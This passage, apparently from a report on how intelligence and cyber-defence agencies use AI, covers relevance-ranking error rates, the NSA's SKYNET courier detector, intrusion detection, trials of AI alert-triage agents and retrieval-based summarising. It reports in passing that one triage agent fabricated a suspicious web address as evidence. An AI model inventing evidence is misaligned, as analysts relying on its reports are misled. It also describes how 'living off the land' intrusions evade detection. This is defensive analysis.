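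Keeling, who co-wrote the study, reports in *Results Are In*, on Relativity's website, that the language-model tool had a recall of 88% and a precision of 29%, against 64% and 39% for the team. These figures imply false-positive rates of about 17% for the tool and 8% for the team. At 17%, the tool would flag 1.7 million of the agency's 10 million messages. But the study's documents all came from one drug company's files, and the rule for relevance was subtle. Most intercepted messages would be much easier to rule out, so the tool's false-positive rate on them would presumably be far lower.

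When Keeling and colleagues tried the same tool on 1,600 documents from a client's past case, it achieved 89% recall and 85% precision. The recall is almost the same as on the opioid files, but the precision is three times as high. A higher share of relevant documents could explain the gap by itself. With the error rates it had on the opioid files, the tool would have reached 85% precision on any collection in which 53% of the documents were relevant. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use to the NSA without the base rate of the collection it was measured on.

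Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyzed Redgrave's data and objected that the two reviews had been measured differently. The team's 64% recall counted only documents that the classifier selected and a human reviewer then confirmed, while the language-model tool's 88% required no human confirmation. The classifier alone had a recall of 97%, but it selected about three quarters of the collection. When human confirmation was also required for the language-model tool's selections, its recall fell to just under 60%.

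The reviewers were in effect a second pass, and they rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, whereas the hypothetical pass loses only 5% of the relevant messages. The common assurance that a human will check whatever the AI flags is therefore weaker than it sounds, because the human may reject relevant items as well as irrelevant ones.

Another possibility is that the reviewers were right and the expert wrong. The reviewers and the expert agreed on only 32% of the documents that either called relevant. Cormack and Grossman cite similar figures from other studies, including 30% and 35% for pairs of judgments involving retired analysts. Even one expert who judged the same documents twice agreed with himself on only 60% to 81%. Two NSA analysts might well disagree as much about whether an ambiguous message concerns missiles, and a tool with 88% recall by one analyst's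 standard could have much lower recall by the other's.

Redgrave's answer key also changed during the study. The researchers showed the expert the tool's reasons for 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the tool had not, and he changed ten of them to relevant. Keeling presents this as a benefit of the tool. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, a commentary for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, replies that nobody can tell from the study whether the tool corrected the expert or merely persuaded him. The researchers never tested whether the tool could also have persuaded him to change documents from relevant to irrelevant.

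Some older results are more encouraging about low base rates. In a 2009 exercise with 569,034 emails, between 0.3% and 1.5% were relevant, depending on the topic. Reviews that combined people with machine learning had precisions of 67% to 88% and recalls of 69% to 87%, according to Cormack and Grossman. At the median base rate of 0.6%, this would mean false-positive rates of very roughly 0.05% to 0.25%. These rates are excellent, but the missile inquiry's base rate is 60 times lower, so the same reviews would have a precision of only about 3% to 11% there.

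A language model may not be the best tool for the job. Cormack and Grossman trained a simple classifier on 2,000 of the Redgrave reviewers' labels, and it did about as well as the language-model tool. Software first converted the documents into numbers, which took less than an hour. Training the classifier and running it on 1.4 million documents then took eight seconds on ordinary hardware. The two researchers developed this training method, so they have a stake in the result, much as Relativity has in Keeling's. But *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) independently reaches the conclusion in its title.

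The obstacle for an intelligence agency is getting the labels. At a base rate of 0.01%, 2,000 randomly chosen messages would probably not include a single relevant one, so the agency has to find the first examples some other way. Analysts may already have thousands of labels for a target they have followed for years. For a new question, they may have only a written description, which favors the language model.

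### Language models as relevance judges

Researchers who build search engines have tested language models on this task more widely than lawyers have. Having people label which results are relevant is slow and expensive, so these researchers would like models to do it instead. They usually check whether the model's labels put competing search engines in the same order as human labels do, and the models do well on this test. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites strong correlations with trained human assessors, but also work showing that models often miss finer distinctions of relevance.

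This test averages over many topics, which is a problem for intelligence work because an analyst has only one. A model can do well on average and still misunderstand that topic. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarizes a large comparison that found weaker agreement when researchers compared search engines on one topic at a time.

The individual labels can be poor even when the averages look good. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on passages that trained people had already labeled. In yes-or-no judgments, the models wrongly called 19% to 45% of all passages relevant and wrongly rejected only 2% to 11%. When nearly everything is irrelevant, a bias toward yes can produce far more false positives than there are relevant passages.

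In the yes-or-no test, the models' confidence scores were almost no help in picking out doubtful judgments for a person to check. Each model's average confidence was above 95% both when it was right and when it was wrong.

Comparing messages in pairs worked better, though the models were inconsistent. The researchers had the models pick the more relevant of two passages, then swapped the order and had them pick again. The choice flipped in 24% to 45% of the pairs. When it stayed the same, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. An agency could use such comparisons to order the top few hundred messages, although it would have to run each comparison twice.

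Yu and colleagues also found that the models responded to superficial features. Shortening a passage without changing its meaning tended to lower its score, so a seven-word message like "Tell Karim the pumps leave on Tuesday" may score too low. Earlier work had shown that models overrate irrelevant passages that contain the words of the query, so two passes can make the same mistake. An irrigation invoice that mentions Karim and pumps gets through a keyword rule because of those words, which may also raise the score the language model gives it.

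The four models had 3 billion to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and were far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Stronger models probably make fewer of these errors. But an agency sifting millions of messages a day has a reason to use small, cheap models for at least the early passes.

### SKYNET

The most detailed public error rates for an NSA ranking program are for phone records, not messages. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) is a set of 20 top-secret slides, dated June 2012, about a search for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. NSA staff had metadata for about 55 million phones that had been seen in Pakistan and nowhere else except possibly Afghanistan. They knew of seven couriers' phones and wanted to find other people who used phones in similar ways.

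The staff described each phone by 80 features of its use and its owner's travel. The couriers' phones, for example, connected to more different cell towers than a typical Pakistani phone. To test a detector, the staff trained it on six of the seven couriers and checked how high the seventh scored against 100,000 randomly chosen phones. They repeated the test so that each courier was left out once. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier.

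Their first detector averaged the known couriers' features and looked for phones close to the average. The second was a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on every phone. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the phone's features. For the third version, the staff added training examples by searching the agency's reports for the word "courier" and collecting mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns.

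The slides give each detector's false-positive rate at 50% recall. The last column of the table assumes, purely for illustration, that 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers.

| Detector | False-positive rate | False alarms in 55 million | Precision with 100 couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | 11 million | 0.0005% |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.05% |
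| Random forest, more examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 1.1% |

Even a rate of 0.008% gives 88 false alarms for every courier found. According to one of the slides, couriers can be found at such low false alarm rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them."

The staff had some evidence that the ranking was better than chance. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones among the 55 million, 21 were already "tasked," meaning the agency was collecting on them, whereas 500 random phones would have included fewer than one on average. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a tasked phone need not belong to a courier, and some of the 21 may have been among the numbers from NSA reports that the detector had trained on.

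One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the probable owner of the highest-scoring phone that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore. According to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), he often traveled to conflict areas to report. The slide lists his employer but also labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he has "absolutely" denied, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. The detector worked as designed by flagging someone who traveled like a courier, as reporters who interview militants do.

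Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the work "bad science" in Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*. His main objection was that seven known cases are too few to train or test a model. He also said the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested the model on the records it was trained on. According to the slides, the staff avoided this at least for the seven couriers, by holding each one out of training. But the sample is still small, and a recall of 50% rests on three or four phones. If the seven couriers belonged to one network with common habits, finding the seventh from the other six is also weak evidence that the model could find couriers elsewhere. Keevers argues more generally, in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, a report for Australia's defense science agency, that such hold-one-out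 tests can't handle the complications of real data.

Ball was milder in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, calling the random forest a good algorithm and blaming the training data and validation. Verhelst and colleagues doubt that more data would be easy to get, since terrorists are few and differ widely in how they prepare and communicate. Yee (2025) goes further in *Construct Validity in Automated Counterterrorism Analysis*, arguing that governments can't agree on what a terrorist is, so software should at most identify particular known individuals.

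The fiercest dispute was about what the NSA did with the scores. Yee, citing another scholar, writes that the US military used SKYNET for drone strikes in Pakistan. If false alarms had led directly to strikes, the numbers in the table would be horrifying. But the slides don't show that scores led directly to strikes, and they describe the findings as preliminary. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, the journalist Martin Robbins questioned whether SKYNET had served as a basis for targeting at all. The article considers it much more likely that metadata analysis was one of several sources that people weighed. That reading would fit another set of NSA slides, described in the ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), which lists "analytic triage" as one of the program's three processes.

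How bad the error rates were depends on how the list was used. A list with 1% precision would be monstrous for choosing people to kill, but it might have been worth having, at least for the agency, if analysts used it to look into phones, starting from the top. Even being looked into harmed Zaidan. The NSA did not answer when SPYSCAPE asked whether it still uses the program or a successor.

### Counting what the software missed

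An analyst can estimate precision by reading some of the flagged messages. Recall is much harder to measure because the missed messages are among the unflagged ones, which nobody plans to read. The usual solution is to read a random sample of the unflagged messages and estimate from it how many relevant ones were missed. Lawyers call the share of unflagged documents that are relevant "elusion," and it is easy to misinterpret.

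*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives an example with 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are relevant. A review picks out 8,500 documents and discards the rest. A check of 1,500 discards finds ten relevant ones, an elusion of 0.67%. At that rate, the 491,500 discards include about 3,300 relevant documents, a third of the relevant total. Recall is therefore only 67%, though the low elusion could be mistaken for a recall of over 99%. Because the estimate depends on just ten documents, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 83%.

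The sample also has to cover every stage where a relevant document can be lost. In the Redgrave study, the team's routine check of the documents it had set aside suggested a recall of 100%, according to Cameron, while the random sample of the whole collection put it at 64%. The routine check missed relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. The NSA's testing would have a similar gap if it covered the ranking software but not the speech recognizer before it or the hurried analyst after it.

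Rare messages make sampling far more expensive. To estimate recall to within five percentage points, a random sample has to contain about 385 relevant documents, as Yang and colleagues explain. If 1% of documents are relevant, that means reading 38,500. At the missile inquiry's base rate of 0.01%, it would mean reading 3.85 million messages, over a third of the collection. (A correction for sampling so much of the collection would reduce this somewhat.)

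A sample of ordinary size from the discard pile would probably contain no relevant messages. After the two passes, the pile holds 145 relevant messages among nearly 10 million, or one in 69,000, so someone who read 10,000 of them would have an 86% chance of finding none. By the statistical "rule of three," if a sample of *n* items contains no relevant ones, the true share is, with 95% confidence, at most about 3/*n*. Here that would allow for up to 3,000 missed messages, three times the number of relevant messages there were to begin with, so the sample would take weeks to read and reveal nothing useful about recall.

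*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns that adjusting the software and drawing new samples until one passes biases the result, because the process is more likely to stop on a sample that passes by chance.

Other designs require less reading. Yang and colleagues describe one by Cormack and Grossman in which people read random documents until they have found ten relevant ones. They then run the review without using these results, and stop once it has found all ten again. In the missile inquiry, people would have to read about 100,000 messages to find the first ten, which is a lot but not unreasonable for a large agency with an important question. Another option is to sample more heavily from messages that scored just below the cut-off, where most of the missed relevant ones probably are.

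A third approach borrows from biologists who estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) adapts one such method. In the simplest version, if one search finds 600 relevant messages, a second finds 500, and 400 appear in both, then the second search caught 400 of the first one's 600, or two thirds. If it also caught two thirds of all relevant messages, there are about 750 in total, and the two searches together missed about 50. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If both miss messages that use the same coded phrases, their results overlap more than those of independent searches would, and the estimate of what they missed is too low.

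It isn't publicly known whether the NSA runs such a check on its ranking tools. If it does, the samplers have to work quickly where messages are stored as briefly as they were in XKEYSCORE, because they can't sample a missed message after the system has deleted it. They would also be reading strangers' messages, on average about 69,000 that had nothing to do with missiles for each of the 145 missed messages they found.

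## Finding intruders in network traffic and logs

Intruders leave few traces among the millions of records that a large computer network produces each day, so searching for them presents the same base-rate problem as searching for missile deals in intercepted email. Imbordino's cybersecurity directorate works with these records every day. Machines write most of them in fixed formats, and nobody has to transcribe or translate them. But an intruder using a stolen password produces almost the same records as the password's owner. The NSA has not published how well its detection works, so the available measurements come from other organizations' networks and from simulations.

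### What the records contain

A connection record gives the addresses of two computers, the time, and the amount of data that passed between them. It would show that a laptop sent 40 gigabytes to a foreign server at 3 a.m., but not what the data contained. A login record gives the account, the machine, and whether the login succeeded. Other records list the programs and commands that ran on each computer and the files that changed.

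Researchers often work with logs that Los Alamos National Laboratory released in 2015. The logs cover 58 days on a real network of about 16,000 computers, according to Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*. During that time, a red team (people who attack a network to test its defenses) broke into some of the machines. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, reports 1.05 billion login records. That is more than 1,000 a day for each computer, far more than people could enter by hand.

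### Signatures, baselines and links

Suppose someone steals the password of an engineer at a company that makes valves for Navy submarines. The simplest way to detect the intruder is to look for signatures, which are known signs of attack such as the address of a server that a hacking group has rented. Software compares every record with a list of signatures and raises an alert when one matches. This method is fast and easy to explain, but it misses an intruder who rents a new server.

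Anomaly detection doesn't need such a list. The software first learns what is normal on the network, such as which machines each account uses and at what hours, and then flags departures from it. It would flag the engineer's account on a laptop the account had never used, even if the engineer had just borrowed the laptop from a colleague.

Neither signal proves much alone, so a third method adds up weak signals about the same account or machine. In Canale's version, every account has a risk score *r* between 0 and 1, and each new signal with weight *w* raises it:

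**New risk = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)**

If a strange laptop, an odd hour and an unfamiliar server each have a weight of 0.4, the engineer's score rises from 0 to 0.4, then 0.64, then 0.78. The system raises an alert at 0.7, so all three signals are needed to trigger one. Signals from rules that fire often count for less. A signal with a raw score of 0.8 keeps a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.07 if it fires 100 times a day. The software can also pass 40% of a signal's weight to linked accounts and machines, so a signal on the laptop raises the score of the server it logged in to.

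Canale tested these methods on a simulated company of 200 employees, modeled on what Google has published about its own systems. The company produced about 415,000 records a day, with 26 types of attack hidden among them. Because analysts can read only a limited number of alerts, the last column shows the share of attacks that each method finds before it raises ten false alarms in a day.

| Method | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
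|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Tuned rules and baselines, added up | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| The same, with risk passed along links | 71% | 19 | 71% |

The signatures found the most attacks but would have been useless to a small team. Passing risk along links helped mainly with attacks that left traces in several layers of the company's systems. It raised the share of those attacks found within the ten-alarm limit from 62% to 81%, compared with a rise from 63% to 66% for attacks confined to one layer.

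These results are best cases, as Canale acknowledges, because the simulated company logs everything and knows who owns every device. Each score also halves every six hours, so if the intruder waits a day between steps, only a sixteenth of the first step's score is left to add to the next. A longer half-life keeps more of the score, but lengthening it from one hour to 24 raised false alarms from about 10 a day to 120. The linked system's detection rate fell from 97% to 30% on types of attack that Canale wrote after tuning the rules. On the real Los Alamos logs, Canale's systems found the red team within the ten-alarm limit only once.

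### Intruders who use the network's own tools

The intruder at the valve maker may not need to install anything, because Windows comes with programs for managing other computers remotely. Administrators use these programs every day. Security specialists call abusing them "living off the land." CISA (2024), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, wrote guidance on the technique with the NSA and other agencies. The agencies had seen Chinese and Russian state hackers use it to stay inside critical infrastructure.

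The method defeats signature-based detection because the programs are genuine and carry valid digital signatures from their makers. It also defeats simple anomaly detection because the baseline has to treat administrators' routine work as normal, and that work includes logging in to dozens of machines, running powerful commands and copying large files at night. An intruder with an administrator's password can do all of this without deviating from the baseline. If the intruder was already in the network while the software was learning, the baseline also includes the intruder's activity.

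Defenders can make the software more sensitive, but then it flags more rare but innocent activity. Larroche, who works for France's national cybersecurity agency, describes this problem in detecting lateral movement, which is an intruder's movement from one computer to another within a network. Detection rules don't solve this problem, because they also raise false alarms when administrators manage machines remotely.

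Poor security practices make intruders even harder to detect. CISA reports that its red teams often found security software with overly broad exceptions for PsExec, a tool for running programs on other computers, because administrators used it regularly. Many organizations had no baseline of normal activity, or kept the default logging settings, which record too little to tell an administrator from an intruder. The agencies recommended detailed central logs that nobody can alter, a baseline for each kind of activity, and automation such as machine learning to continually compare the logs with the baselines. The NSA was one of those agencies, and the recommendation came more than two years before Imbordino's remarks.

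Published results for such software should be discounted somewhat. Larroche compared how researchers had prepared the Los Alamos logs before testing their detectors. One team had removed a random selection of users whom the red team never touched, which automatically removes false alarms. A real defender can't do this without knowing in advance which accounts are safe. The reported test of another detector used only about the last nine days of the logs, although the red team did nothing after day 30. When Larroche retested three widely cited detectors under consistent rules, the results differed significantly from the published ones.

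### From a strange login to a confirmed intrusion

At 2:10 a.m. the engineer's account logs in to the valve maker's file server from an unfamiliar laptop. A minute later, a built-in Windows tool runs on the server with a long, partly encoded command. Together, the two events trigger an alert that consists of a rule number, two addresses and the command.

A language model can first explain the alert by decoding the command and describing in a sentence what it does. Analysts already use chatbots for this. In a ten-month field study, 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, 31% of them to understand commands, according to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

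Next, the analyst has to pull the related records, and each search depends on the one before. The address in the alert is temporary, so the analyst looks up which device had it at 2:10, then who owns the device, then what else the device did that night. The analyst checks an outside address with a service that tracks malicious ones. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, found that analysts at a university spent much of their shifts copying values between browser tabs for searches like these. An agent can run the whole series of searches. At the valve maker, it finds that the laptop belongs to a colleague in accounting and that it copied 6,000 drawings from the server after the login.

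The agent can then compare these findings with past reports. It might learn from the company's earlier cases that the accounting laptop had set off a minor alert a week before. At the NSA, it could also check the findings against intelligence on foreign hackers, and a match would make a weak case strong.

Finally, the agent proposes a verdict with its evidence. The danger is what *SIR-Bench* (2026) calls "alert parroting," a report that restates the alert without adding any new finding. Such a report could reach the right verdict by luck. A finding like the 6,000 copied drawings shows that the agent investigated.

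A person still has to confirm the intrusion. The analyst phones the engineer, who was asleep, and learns that the colleague in accounting has been on leave for two weeks. Neither fact was in the logs. The analyst can now disconnect the laptop and cancel both passwords. Banstola and colleagues deliberately limited their agent to reading records, so it could not take such actions, and a failed run did no harm beyond a wasted investigation.

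### Studies of analysts working with AI

Banstola and colleagues ran the most useful independent study, with money from the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in the university's security operations center, which handles its alerts, and built an agent there. Six other analysts then used the agent on 108 real cases between April and July 2026.

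Two larger trials randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, but both involved the product's maker. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), Bono, a Microsoft employee, tested a Microsoft product with analysts who judged emails that users had reported as phishing (messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords). The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, worked with Dropzone AI on a trial of the company's software. Dropzone supported the project, though the association says the company had no influence on the content. *ContextBuddy* (2025), a much smaller experiment, gave people AI hints about which features of an intrusion alert to look at.

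| Study | People and cases | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banstola and colleagues | 6 analysts, 108 real alerts | 30–50% saved (estimate) | Not measured; analysts kept the AI's verdict in 67% of cases |
| Bono | 167 analysts, 25 emails each | Up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute | Up to 77% higher on a combined score of precision and recall |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 people, 2 alerts | 45–61% faster | 22–29% higher |
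| *ContextBuddy* | About 13 people, 4 alerts each | 142 seconds an alert instead of 187 | 86.5% instead of 65.4% |

The sample size for *ContextBuddy* is inferred from its percentages, which are all multiples of one thirteenth or one fifty-second. A version that let people switch between all the features and the selected ones did not improve accuracy and saved almost no time.

The university's time saving is less certain than it looks, because nobody timed the analysts before they got the agent. One analyst closed cases in a median of 7.6 minutes with the agent and remembered needing about 15 by hand. Another took a median of 20.6 minutes with the agent, but had estimated 8 minutes by hand for a routine case and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so the agent could have made this analyst faster or slower, depending on how many cases were complex. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the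 agent, and may have picked the ones that suited it.

The analysts reused at least some of the text in the agent's reports in 91% of cases, far more often than they accepted its verdict. The agent labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 concerned a service that lets people reach their own computers from outside. The analysts knew this was ordinary on a campus full of students, but the agent lacked that information. An NSA analyst who has watched one military network for years presumably knows many such things, and somebody would have to write them down before an agent could use them.

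The agent also made up evidence once, naming a suspicious web address that was in neither the alert nor any search result. An analyst caught it by asking where the address had come from. Analysts almost never used the agent until the researchers made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. In the final weeks, they used it in almost half of all cases. The agent ran on a small open model on one machine inside the center, so nothing confidential had to leave the building.

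Bono calculated Microsoft's 6.5-fold gain using emails from a set of 93 on which the agent had made no mistakes, and assumed that analysts never looked at emails the agent had cleared. About 83% of the gain came from skipping those emails. The gain fell to about threefold under the assumption that a fifth of the emails were malicious and the agent had a precision and recall of 80%. At that accuracy, analysts with the agent found no more of the malicious emails than analysts without it.

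Bono also planted false verdicts that marked malicious emails as safe, to see whether analysts would notice. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of these emails, while those without it missed 17%. This is a clear case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Bono concludes that people may as well not review what the agent clears. That might be acceptable for phishing reports at a company, but it is a poor rule for catching a spy who sends one carefully written email to a submarine engineer.

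None of these trials supports Rajiv Gupta's figures of "10x, 20x, 100x." Gupta may have had other tasks in mind, such as searching logs, which software has always done thousands of times faster than people.

### When the AI decides alone

Larger savings would require the AI to close most alerts by itself. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The AI received one alert at a time and had to search the logs for evidence. The researchers tried five common ways of organizing a language model's work, and with each, the model wrongly closed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

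Many of the errors came from empty searches. One of the five setups closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned records. A search can come back empty because nothing happened, or because the model searched the wrong hour or machine. Asking the model to review its own work made the results worse. In one setup, the review corrected 25 decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong.

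Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that must find positive evidence that the activity is harmless, or search thoroughly, before it closes an alert. One component investigates, another challenges its conclusion and a third decides. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, and each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents to process. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating component alone found the same share of attacks as the full system, so most of the gain probably came from better searching rather than from the debate between components.

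The test used GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and current models are far stronger. The choice of attacks is a more lasting weakness. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from noisy scans of a website, which are very different from living off the land. The improved system missed all three alerts from another kind of scan and one of the two alerts from attempts to gain greater privileges. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, it missed one of 20.

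Models do much better when given the relevant evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), each alert came with the relevant recording of network traffic. On one set of 100 alerts, GPT-5 judged 98% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 96% correctly. Both models are newer than GPT-4.1, so the two tests aren't strictly comparable, but finding the evidence is probably harder for AI than judging it.

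Canale tested Google's Gemini 4, a model from late 2026, and an older, smaller Google model. As a filter on the simulated company's alerts, each removed about 90% of the false alarms but also between 31% and 44% of the attacks that the earlier stages had found. Canale then gave Gemini 4 better alerts and added fixed rules. The most serious alerts went straight to people, and the model could close the rest only if it reported high confidence. In three simulated runs, this system lost none of the 25 attacks that depended on the model's judgment, but in three further runs it lost 4 of 23. Much of the protection came from the rules, since about 80% of the detected attacks in the first three runs reached people regardless of what the model concluded.

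Practitioners seem to hold a similar view. Most of the 25 interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) valued language models for writing reports and summarizing threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analyzing incidents.

### How fast intruders move

The argument for accepting some of these errors is that people are too slow. Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA from 2018 to 2024, said in October 2026 that intruders needed hours to spread through a network when he took over, but that by 2025 the average was 29 minutes. Otto reports that Nakasone recalled an old rule giving defenders one minute to notice an intrusion, ten to decide what to do and 60 to do it. The average intruder would reach a second machine in less than half the time allowed for that last step. Nakasone also spoke of a "defender's window," a period in which attackers have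 not yet made full use of AI. He sits on the board of OpenAI, which sells AI to defenders.

The 29-minute average comes from CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that sells tools for responding faster. The fastest case took 27 seconds, and in another the thieves began copying data within four minutes of getting in. CrowdStrike says the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes for that year. Most of the fall since 2018 had therefore happened by 2024, and we can't tell from the average alone how much of it is due to AI.

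The figure is also an average for criminals. Thieves who want a ransom have reason to hurry, while a foreign intelligence service may prefer to stay hidden for years. CISA and its partners described intruders with "persistent, long-term access" and investigations that took months at large organizations. An AI that searched a year of old logs might be worth more against the spies who matter most to the NSA than one that answered in 12.7 seconds. Speed could matter a great deal against criminals or a state preparing sabotage. A network's owner could let software disconnect a suspicious laptop automatically, since an employee would lose an hour's work if the software were wrong. Mistakenly shutting off a server that runs a power plant could do far more harm.

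Much of this hurry would be unnecessary if the intruders had not got in. Five days before Imbordino's remarks, the NSA (2026) released *Best Practices for Cyber Hygiene*, warning that attackers use AI to automate intrusions. These attacks exploit old weaknesses, such as software without the latest fixes, weak login checks and badly configured systems. Its urgent remedies are also familiar: listing what is on the network, requiring a second proof of identity at login and installing fixes.

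At the summit, Jason Bilnoski of the FBI's Cyber Division said that the measures that would have stopped past attacks will also stop attacks over the next year and a half, according to CIO Dive. The joint warning that Imbordino signed in June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), gives organizations five practical steps, none of which requires AI. The signers separately recommend AI for defense, but add that success "will not come from having the most tools."

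This argument is strong for a company choosing between an AI product and a year of overdue repairs. It is weaker against the NSA's plans, because the agency also has to find intruders in networks whose owners did not do the repairs. A second proof of identity would probably have stopped the thief at the valve maker, but once the thief was inside, the logs were the only way to find them.

### Cyber Command's request for AI money

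US Cyber Command, which shares a director with the NSA, has given the clearest public sign of how much the military wants such tools. Its request for its "AI for Cyber Operations" program rose from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). The stated purpose in the budget documents is to find malicious activity and respond "faster than human operators alone can achieve."

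The 2,660% increase is so large partly because the $5 million was the command's first dedicated spending on AI, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). The request covers intelligence gathering and attacks on other countries' networks, including faster selection of targets, as well as finding intruders. For defense, it would pay for standardized reports and quicker analysis of malicious software. It would also give staff access to language models at several levels of classification.

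The command expects to need $124 million in fiscal 2028, but only $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. Breaking Defense gives no reason for the drop. The command may expect to spend less once the systems are built, or it may plan to move the cost to other budgets. An unnamed command official told Matishak that AI efforts there are scattered, with everyone "doing their own 'home brew' thing." Other sources wanted the new chief AI officer, Ronzelle Green, to bring those efforts together.

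## Language models that search, combine and summarize

Software that ranks messages or alerts leaves the analyst to work out which items belong together. Imbordino's phrase "disparate pieces of information" fits this stage best. Language models can now do a version of this work by searching a collection, reading the results and writing an answer with citations. They can also connect unrelated facts, and the NSA's targets, who write much of what the agency collects, have good reason to encourage such mistakes.

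### Five fragments

Suppose the analyst on the missile-parts inquiry wants to know whether the trading company's pumps are going to its government's missile institute. The five items relevant to this question are scattered among millions of others.

| Item | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A | Intercepted call, 6 March 2026 | The purchasing manager tells the freight broker, "Tell Karim the pumps leave on Tuesday" |
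| B | Invoice attached to an email, 6 March | Twelve pumps, sold to K. Haddad |
| C | Port register, Tuesday 10 March | The freighter sails and is due at its destination on 21 March |
| D | Intercepted email, 12 March | An engineer at the missile institute writes that "Mr. K. promises delivery before the 24th" |
| E | Another agency's report, 2024 | "Plant 12" buys electronics from a dealer named Khalil, whom the staff call Mr. K. |

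The first four fit together if Karim, K. Haddad and Mr. K. are the same person. On this reading, the company is supplying the missile program, and its ship arrives three days before the institute's deadline.

The reading is probably wrong. Plant 12 is an old name for the institute, so E shows that the institute already had a Mr. K., who sells electronics and isn't Karim. If the engineer meant Khalil, D is about a different delivery, and nothing connects the pumps to the institute.

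The evidence supports only "probably." E is two years old, and the institute may since have found a second supplier whose name begins with K. E removes the reason for linking the pumps to the institute, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. A good answer would explain these limits and suggest what to look for next, such as who collected the pumps at the port.

### From a question to a cited answer

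A language model can't read millions of documents every time someone asks a question. Most systems therefore search first and give the model only what the search finds, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, often of a few hundred words, and converts each passage into numbers, as in ranking by similarity. When the analyst types a question, the software converts it too and retrieves the passages with the closest numbers, perhaps the top 20. Many systems add an ordinary word search, because searching by meaning works poorly for names and invoice numbers. The language model then receives the question and the labeled passages, and writes an answer with a passage label after each claim.

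Splitting a document can separate a passage from the context needed to understand it. Page 31 of a forty-page shipping contract may state that "he will pay on delivery," while his name appears only on page 2. Developers can let passages overlap, or add a line to each describing the document it came from. They can also make the passages longer, but a long passage may cover several subjects, and then its numbers represent none of them well.

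In the pumps case, a single search would probably find A, B and D, which mention pumps or the institute. It could easily miss C, which contains only a ship's name and two dates, and would be even more likely to miss E, which mentions neither pumps nor the institute's current name. If the search had a 90% chance of finding each of the five items, independently of the others, it would find all five 59% of the time. The chance of finding the most important item may be lower than 90%, since evidence against a story is often worded differently from the story.

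Without E, the model might write: "The company shipped twelve pumps to Karim Haddad on 10 March (A, B, C). Haddad, known as Mr. K., promised the institute delivery before 24 March (D)." An analyst who checks the second sentence against D will find the institute, Mr. K. and the 24th, but may not notice that Haddad's name isn't there.

A second program that compares each sentence with the passage it cites would have a fair chance of catching this, but less chance of catching a subtler version: "The pumps left on 10 March (A, C). Mr. K. promised the institute delivery before the 24th (D)." The cited passages fully support both sentences, but readers will draw the wrong conclusion because the model put them side by side.

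The software also has to leave out passages the analyst isn't cleared to read, or the model could reveal them in its summary. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI, CISA and three allied countries, advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. An answer that combined a secret call with a public port register would therefore be secret. If the agency that wrote E bars the analyst from reading it, the search will skip it and the answer won't show that it exists.

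### Agents that follow leads

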